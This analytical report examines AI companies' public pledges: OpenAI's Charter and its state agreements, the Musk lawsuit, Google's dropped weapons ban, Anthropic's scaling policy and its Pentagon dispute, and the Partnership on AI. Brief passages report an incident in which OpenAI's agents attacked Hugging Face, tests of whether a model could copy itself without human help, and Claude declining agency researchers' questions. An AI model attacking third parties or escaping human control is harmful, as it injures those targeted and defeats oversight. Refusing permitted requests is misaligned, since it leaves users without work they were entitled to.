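| Consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues | The directors' reasons, if anyone recorded them |
| Let the non-profit's safety committee halt a release | Whether the committee has the power; nothing says when it must use it |
| Mitigate risks to teenagers and others | Very little, since there is no standard |

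The duty to consider only the mission matters most for the pledge. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders if they treated helping Anthropic as a safety issue, but they could weigh that cost against the mission if they treated it as a business decision. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the cost could be very large. The agreement doesn't specify who decides whether something is a safety issue. Handing over a large part of the company's assets would also need the non-profit's written approval if it amounted to a sale.

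Delaware's terms require OpenAI to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, while California's require it to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use." A court could read the California wording as a duty to follow the principles or only as a duty to keep the Charter online. Neither state lists a change to the Charter's text among the events that require notice, although Delaware requires notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

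Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI has recommitted to the pledge, and quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition also concedes that the pledge isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. An attorney general could therefore object if OpenAI abandoned the Charter altogether, but would find it much harder to make the company stop competing with a particular rival.

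Some critics doubt that the non-profit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly too strong, since the non-profit's board fired Altman in November 2023. But his return within days lends some support to Weissman's doubts about who was in control.

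The overlap between the two boards is a more lasting problem. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before its deadline for having a second director who doesn't also serve on the company's board. Nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* accurately calls this the bare minimum, but it is also what California had agreed to. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

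The safety provisions may soon be tested. California's attorney general is investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. The safety committee had the power to demand precautions before the incident, so the investigators could ask what its members knew and did.

### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles to guide OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the Charter's pledge to assist a rival.

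| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, and assist it | Expect periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects |
| Power | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist its consolidation "in the hands of the few"; make key decisions democratically |
| Prosperity | Benefits for all | Cheap AI for everyone; governments may need new economic models |
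| Safety | Do the research that makes AGI safe | Continue that research; release systems in steps and relax limits as evidence comes in |
| Revision | No procedure; the Charter is to guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Openness about when, how and why the principles change |

The nearest equivalent to the pledge is Altman's statement that he expects collaboration will sometimes be necessary to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". It is broader than the pledge in that it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But it doesn't specify what would trigger collaboration, and OpenAI could collaborate with a rival on safety while competing with it on everything else.

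Altman's general reason for revising the principles is that the future is unpredictable and OpenAI must update its positions as it learns. He also acknowledges that the company has far more influence than before. He gives one example of a past mistake, calling the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "misplaced". He doesn't mention the pledge or explain its absence, although the same document promises openness about such changes.

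Altman could have argued for dropping the pledge from his own principles. He wants powerful AI spread among many people instead of "a small handful of companies". If OpenAI helped the leading company finish first, there would be fewer companies at the frontier and the leader would become stronger. The Charter had the same tension from the start, since it contains both the pledge and the promise to avoid undue concentration of power. A supporter of the pledge could answer that one careful project is safer than several hurried ones, but that answer depends on a judgement about which danger is worse.

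Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, and a copy of OpenAI's website from 24 June 2026 still has it in full, with the pledge and its suggested trigger unchanged. So Desmarais went further than the evidence in reporting that the new text means OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. The agreement with California may be why the page remained, since OpenAI could hardly remove it without breaking the agreement. Yet in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. The company therefore has two public sets of principles and no rule about which one prevails where they differ.

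heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggests that the stand against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation, given that OpenAI is now one of the most powerful companies in the industry. Altman's defence of his spending is that OpenAI buys so much computing capacity in order to make AI cheap enough for everyone. Both could be true. Cheap access would spread the use of AI, but the company that owned the systems could still change the price or withdraw them. (In November 2026 the company went on to propose limits on superintelligence itself, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.)

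### Musk v. OpenAI

When Altman published his principles, a court in Oakland was about to hear Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its original ones. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024, a year after founding a competitor, xAI. According to Fortune (2026), he had narrowed the case by the time of the trial to two claims: breach of charitable trust (that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (that others had unfairly profited from it). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

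Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit, and that advanced AI needed more money than a non-profit could raise, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They also called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk's position was weakened by his own proposal in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla.

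On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore didn't rule on his allegations (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

The law allowed three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and two to bring the unjust-enrichment claim. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) counts back from the lawsuit to give cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he only understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation in 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so closely involved in its early years should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

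The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. According to DW, she told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew was a question of fact. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes law professor Shari Diamond as saying that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so an appeal would be against the judge's own decision.

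Musk promised to appeal at once but couldn't do so automatically, because other parts of the case were unfinished. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of a copy of the court record dated 13 October 2026, found that she had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. An xAI appeal that the press reported over the summer is part of a separate trade-secrets case. Musk's competition-law claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continue, as do OpenAI's counterclaims, and a judge from Alabama has been mediating since July.

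The jury thought Musk should have sued years earlier, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. The pledge to assist a rival was never at issue. The case shows that time limits suit promises of this kind badly, because an organisation can move away from them in small steps. Musk waited until the change was obvious, but a donor who sued in 2019, when OpenAI still had a profit cap and a non-profit in charge, would have had little harm to point to.

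OpenAI's other defence would be another obstacle for anyone relying on the Charter. Musk could at least say that he had given money for a stated purpose. If OpenAI refused to help Anthropic, Anthropic would have to persuade a court that a statement on a rival's website, for which it had paid nothing, was a binding promise. The attorneys general don't have that problem because they have a signed agreement. Its most effective clause so far, also one of the plainest, gave OpenAI a year to appoint a director, and OpenAI appointed one.

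## Company pledges on weapons, surveillance and pausing

It is easier to tell whether a company has kept or withdrawn a specific promise than whether OpenAI has benefited all of humanity. Google promised in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons and removed the promise in February 2025. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Two days later it refused to drop two limits on the military use of its models, and the US government responded by excluding it from defence work.

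### Google's list and Project Maven

Google's promise followed staff protests over Project Maven, a US military programme for which Google developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The protests led Google to say it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

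The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. One was weapons, which Google defined as technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". A guided missile clearly fits this definition, but Maven, the project that prompted the pledge, might not. An analyst could use software that picks out vehicles in drone footage to choose a target or to keep civilians away from one, and Google could have said that the software's principal purpose was analysis.

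The other items were looser. Google ruled out surveillance only if it violated "internationally accepted norms", and governments disagree about what those norms are. It ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but reserved the right to proceed with a risky one if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The last item ruled out uses that violated international law and human rights. Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

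### The removal of the list

Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) found that an archived copy of Google's website still had all four items on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February. Its new text, quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This replaces a list of uses that Google would reject with a procedure that could end in approval for almost any lawful use, and the users whose goals count could include an army.

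Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that Google's AI principles needed updating because the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

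The point about technology is weak, since a company can refuse to build weapons however common AI becomes. The argument about democracies is more serious, because if an authoritarian state arms itself with AI while the best companies elsewhere refuse to help their own governments, democracies could be less able to defend themselves. But the 2018 principles already allowed most kinds of military work, so this argument justifies the change only if democracies need Google's help specifically with weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and Manyika don't show that they do, since they appeal to national security only in general terms.

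In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the American privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its promise and replacing a clear commitment with vague language. Google had published the principles on its own authority, though, and didn't need anyone else's consent to change them.

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, said in interviews afterwards that Google had agreed not to use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders know of the condition mainly from Hassabis, who helped negotiate it. They can't tell who could waive it or whether it survived DeepMind's merger with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023. By 2025 Hassabis was defending the removal of Google's later, wider ban.

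### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was about its own development work. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the containment levels for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It could also reach level 3 by passing half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. "Catastrophic" meant damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

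Each level had its own rules on preventing theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow those rules. For example, if a model in training was about to reach level 3 in March and the required security would not be ready until June, training had to stop until June. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission on the British government's proposals, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

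Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the 2023 policy that it would not count other companies' language models when measuring how much risk its own model added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". Under this rule, Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's dangerous model.

Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training a level 3 model. It judged its own compliance. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate. If they couldn't show this, Anthropic was to restrict deployment and further scaling, although the two could approve interim measures that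 gave the same level of assurance.

Some evidence suggests that the policy changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had developed more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with level 3, and had activated that level's safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and the company might have built similar filters anyway. But the account links a particular safeguard to the rule that prompted it, and most sets of principles have no such link to a specific action. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

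### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The policy (2026) still requires the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. One example of such a model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

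| Situation | 2023 policy, if safeguards are inadequate | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay as needed, until the lead is no longer significant |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| The race is close and a rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No duty to delay |

The situation in the last row is probably the most likely. The duty to match rivals' safeguards requires strong evidence about every rival, so one careless company would be enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic had five close rivals and each independently had an 80% chance of adequate safeguards, the chance that all five did would be about 33%.

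In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on rivals posing similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must both approve the report. The board can still change the policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

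Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results did not prove that the models were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had appeared. Higher levels might also require security that no single company could provide. RAND had called protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

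Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so leniently that it would always comply. It argued that admitting the problem was better than undermining the policy this way. That seems right, because when a company drops a rule openly, outsiders can at least see what it has dropped.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic has a defence based on the text, since the 2023 policy allowed for updates and the company published the new version openly. But the critics have the stronger argument about the policy's purpose. A promise to pause most needed to withstand competition, and in 2023 Anthropic had specifically rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse. It then gave "heightened competition"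 and weak regulation as its reasons for the change, in a statement to Business Insider relayed by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, a freedom that a company with no policy would also have.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic accepted military work. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to win defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. The American military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

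Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). These bans applied to a particular customer's use of a particular product, unlike the Asilomar clause against an arms race.

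Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Harris and Cho quote it as saying that "today's frontier AI models" were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that could disappear if the models improved. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, which better technology would not change. Only the surveillance ban therefore comes close to a strict red line, and it doesn't protect people outside the United States.

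In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its pause commitment, he met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept this language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government could now also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It normally reserves the supply chain risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

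In a television interview that November, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The two prohibitions in the court's opinion are narrower, and a court record is better evidence than an interview, although other parts of the terms may have supported his complaint.

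### The split in the courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

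The main legal difference was whether the supplier had to have hostile intent. The law in the California case required it, and nobody had shown any. The Washington judges decided that their law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing, did not, so the department needed only a reasonable concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence satisfied the judges: Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms ruled out a possible military operation. The department feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the 2018 act too.

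The department's fear is reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. But that is a reason to buy a different system, and the department's conduct casts doubt on the urgency. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In mid-September, more than a week after the 180 days ran out, it was still preparing to move its classified work elsewhere by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department could answer that replacing software takes time and that removing it during a war would have been more dangerous.

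Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former senior security officials filed in support. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their filing. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making the formal determination, which they called "conclusion first and justification later". They also warned that no company could keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the department disliked might bring the same penalty.

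On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won one case and lost the other, and it needed to win both. Contractors that rely on Claude for defence work remain exposed, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned clients. Michael said in November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". The exclusion doesn't cover the whole government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted American public-sector security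 teams could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to find software flaws, even on work covered by arms-export rules.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon during Anthropic's dispute with the department. On 8 July 2026 it published principles for its defence contracts that prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

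These exclusions cover both uses that Anthropic had refused and add a third, so it is puzzling that the department accepted OpenAI and punished Anthropic. Part of the explanation may be who decides when a use is excluded. A supplier that lets the customer interpret the contract is much less trouble, even if the wording is the same. OpenAI wrote that the role of companies like itself was to help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would break its terms, and the court counted this against the company.

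The wording is open to interpretation. Suppose a model ranks 200 possible targets and an officer approves each one after five seconds. OpenAI could say that the officer, not the model, directs the weapon. A critic could reply that nobody can assess a target in five seconds, so the model has in effect made the decision. Someone must settle such disputes during a war, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about them.

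By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies, including Google, in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. If Hegseth's January directive applied to Google's agreement, the company presumably accepted some form of "any lawful use". Google's 2018 list might have prevented that, but the company had removed it 15 months earlier.

### How the pledges compare

| Pledge | Precision | Cost of keeping it | Who could change it | Who could object | Outcome |
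|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale condition, 2014 | Terms not public | Military and intelligence work | Not public | Presumably the founders | Unclear |
| Google's list, 2018 | Fairly clear on weapons, vague on surveillance | Defence contracts | Google | Staff, by protesting or resigning | Removed, 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Detailed to level 3, undefined above it | Possibly its place at the frontier | Anthropic | Staff and trustees, without a veto | Replaced, 2026 |
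| Anthropic's military limits | Two named uses | Defence business | Anthropic and its customer | The customer | Kept |
| OpenAI's exclusions, 2026 | Three named uses | Little so far | OpenAI and its customer | The customer | In force |

A pledge's precision doesn't explain very well whether the company kept it. Anthropic's pause commitment was the most detailed of these pledges, with test scores and security standards, but the company still gave it up. The detail may even have made it easier to see how expensive the higher levels would be.

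Whether a company could amend a pledge on its own mattered more. Google and Anthropic each rewrote a public policy without anyone else's agreement, and each could choose when to do it. Anthropic's military limits were in a contract, so the government had to ask for the change, and Anthropic had to answer by a deadline while the press followed the dispute. Anthropic could have accepted the change by signing, but the public would have known it had done so under threat.

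The potential losses probably mattered too. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its position in the whole industry, whereas refusing Hegseth lost it one very large customer and the contractors who depended on that customer. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, though no court has tested that figure. Anthropic also made gains. Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude, and the company's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81.3 billion. The refusal was still a risk in February, when nobody at the company could have known how customers and investors would respond.

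In 2018 Google's employees forced the company to adopt a pledge, but the pledge gave them no formal say in its removal. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is somewhat better, because it lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and promises them protection from retaliation. That procedure covers breaches of the current policy, but not a decision by the board to weaken it.

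## The Partnership on AI and its tenets

No single member of the Partnership on AI can rewrite its eight tenets the way Google rewrote its own principles. Whether a member has to take notice of them depends on how the association works.

### The founding, the board and the money

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, with Google's subsidiary DeepMind, announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. According to their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the members planned to do research, recommend best practices and publish under an open licence. The Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Its first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) hoped it would build new models of "engagement,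 collaboration, and accountability".

The founders promised outsiders an equal share of the board. In 2017 six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy joined six from companies, which by then included Apple. Google and DeepMind take turns in a single seat. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve the overall strategy but have no say in the findings of particular projects, so a company can't use its seat to suppress a report that threatens its profits.

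The Partnership later changed its bylaws to let the board grow to 18 and to open the company seats to firms other than the founders. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* promises a "multistakeholder balance" between the two sides. This is looser than equal numbers, although the governance page still describes an equal split.

Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropies the other 47%, according to its *PAI Annual Report 2025* (2026). The companies' main contributions go to general running costs, so a company can't pay for a study it likes or cut off one it dislikes, though it can stop paying altogether by leaving.

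An organisation joins by applying to the board, and companies then make an annual contribution. The published procedure doesn't require applicants to show that their conduct already matches the tenets. The 2025 report lists about 140 partners, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Future of Life Institute and the Montreal institute Mila. Anthropic and xAI are not on the list, so the tenets don't cover every frontier developer.

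### What the tenets require

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists eight commitments that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold." Most are about how people should discuss and study AI.

| Tenet | Kind | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Substantive | Members and the Partnership |
| 2. Educate and listen to the public, and answer its questions | Procedural | Mainly the Partnership |
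| 3. Commit to open research and dialogue on AI's implications | Procedural | Members and the Partnership |
| 4. AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders | Procedural | Members that do research |
| 5. Include representatives of business | Procedural | The Partnership |
| 6. Maximise benefits and address challenges, through five listed duties | Mostly substantive | Mainly members |
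| 7. People should be able to understand and interpret AI systems | Substantive | Members that build systems |
| 8. Create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists | Procedural | Members and the Partnership |

In the tenets, "we" sometimes means the members and sometimes the Partnership itself. Only the Partnership can give business representation within the Partnership, as tenet 5 requires. But the Partnership sells no AI systems, so the duty in tenet 6 to make AI robust and reliable must fall on the companies that do. Where a tenet could apply to either, a member could argue that the Partnership had met the commitment on its behalf, for example by holding a conference.

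Tenet 1 has almost the same wording as the later Asilomar clause on shared benefit, and the same weaknesses. It also adds "seek to", so a company that tried and failed would still have complied.

The five duties under tenet 6 are to protect privacy and security, to respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, to keep researchers socially responsible, to make AI robust and secure, and to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The last comes closest to a red line. It is firmer than Asilomar's "widely shared ethical ideals" because conventions have written texts and some have courts. But "opposing" such AI is a weaker commitment than Google's 2018 list, which ruled out building it, because a company can oppose something in a speech. The duty is broader than Google's, though, since it covers what other people build and use.

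The tenets do not prohibit lawful weapons. Google dropped its ban on developing AI for weapons but was still a partner at the end of 2025, and nothing in the tenets suggests that it shouldn't have been.

Under Tenet 7, AI should be understandable "for purposes of explaining the technology". This qualification means a bank could satisfy the tenet by publishing a clear general account of how its lending model works, without ever telling a customer why it refused her a loan.

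### Who could find a member in breach

Suppose a member company sells face-recognition software to a government, which uses it to track a religious minority, and a human-rights group in the Partnership complains under tenet 6. The company could reply that the government committed the violation, or that its contract forbade this use. It could add that members only "endeavor" to uphold the tenets.

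The Partnership's public account of its governance includes no procedure for ruling on such a complaint or for expelling anyone. The board would be the natural judge, since it approves applications. If it could expel a member by simple majority, the six non-profit directors on the original board of 12, voting together, would have needed at least one company director's vote. If the accused company held a seat and its director had to stand aside, the six would have outnumbered the five remaining company directors.

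Expulsion would do a large company little harm beyond embarrassment, and would save it the annual contribution. A small non-profit that depended on the Partnership for access to the companies would lose more.

Face recognition divided the members in 2020. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, had led or supported bans on it. The Partnership produced an educational resource about face recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Terah Lyons, then its executive director, said the Partnership judged each topic by where it could have the most impact and was not always best placed to take a stance.

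### Baidu and Access Now leave

Two members left in 2020, neither because it was found to have breached the tenets. One was the search company Baidu, which had joined in 2018 and was the Partnership's only Chinese company. Knight (2020), in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, reported that Baidu cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. Lyons said Baidu remained committed to the mission and hoped to return in 2021.

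The cost of membership can't have been much of a burden for Baidu. The Partnership had 23 for-profit members and projected revenue of $8.1 million. Even if companies had provided all of it, the average contribution would have been about $350,000, or roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Relations between the United States and China were getting worse, and Washington had restricted trade with several Chinese AI companies, though not with Baidu. Politics may have played a part, but neither side said so. Baidu isn't among the partners in the 2025 report.

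Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, left the Partnership about a year after joining. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethical principles could only be a first step. In its resignation letter of 13 October 2020, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

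The letter also gave a reason that had little to do with the companies' behaviour. Access Now wanted red lines and an outright ban on technologies such as face recognition that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership's publications could never match that position. It was probably right, because an association that looks for common ground between a product's sellers and the people campaigning to ban it will have trouble recommending a ban. Asilomar's 90% rule kept divisive clauses off the list in much the same way.

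Lyons replied in her interview with VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their membership. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, and work on fairness and transparency that she said had influenced several companies, which she declined to name.

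Entering a contest is a smaller step than changing a product, and nobody can check a claim about unnamed companies. Access Now couldn't see inside the companies either, so its letter is good evidence of how they treated civil-society members but weaker evidence of what they did elsewhere. Still, if a company had changed an important practice, the Partnership had strong reason to name it, and would have needed only one good example to make its case.

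It is hard to tell whether civil society's role kept shrinking. Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were all members in 2020 but are missing from the 2025 list of partners, which includes no reasons for their absence. The ACLU and the free-expression group Article 19 are still listed.

### Whether the Partnership drifted into writing guidance

The Partnership on AI intended to publish guidance from the start. The first of four goals in its *Frequently Asked Questions* is to develop and share best practices for researching, testing and using AI. The founding documents therefore don't support the conclusion that the Partnership gave up on its tenets and settled for publishing advice.

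Much of it also serves the tenets fairly directly. In its 2023 *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, the Partnership takes up tenet 1 and the aim of Asilomar's shared-prosperity clause, asking developers, employers, policymakers and unions to steer AI so that everyone shares its economic benefits. In April 2026 the Windfall Trust, the proposed body for distributing AI profits, became a partner.

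Results in this area have come slowly. According to *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (Partnership on AI, 2026), speakers at the Partnership's forum in Geneva in July 2026 reported that AI assistance had raised call-centre productivity by 14% to 15% while wages had not kept pace. They also gave examples of workers who had influenced how employers use AI, including a writers' guild that negotiated protections. The guild won these through collective bargaining, which gives workers a power over employers that guidelines don't.

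The charge of drift is stronger when applied to the duty to oppose harmful AI. In a 2019 report on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice, the Partnership opposed the use of algorithms to score defendants before trial. The following year it published a paper arguing that the Bureau of Prisons should not use PATTERN, a scoring tool the agency was using to decide whom to release early during the pandemic. It called the tool racially biased. These were clear positions against particular uses, as tenet 6 requires.

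Such stands are also rare. The ten-year timeline in Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists only the PATTERN paper under the heading of taking a stand against misuse. The later entries are mostly frameworks, meetings and citations by governments. A celebratory timeline is selective, but the Partnership would have had reason to include another stand if it had taken one. PATTERN was also a government tool, so opposing it probably cost the technology companies nothing, whereas Amazon and Microsoft had face recognition to sell.

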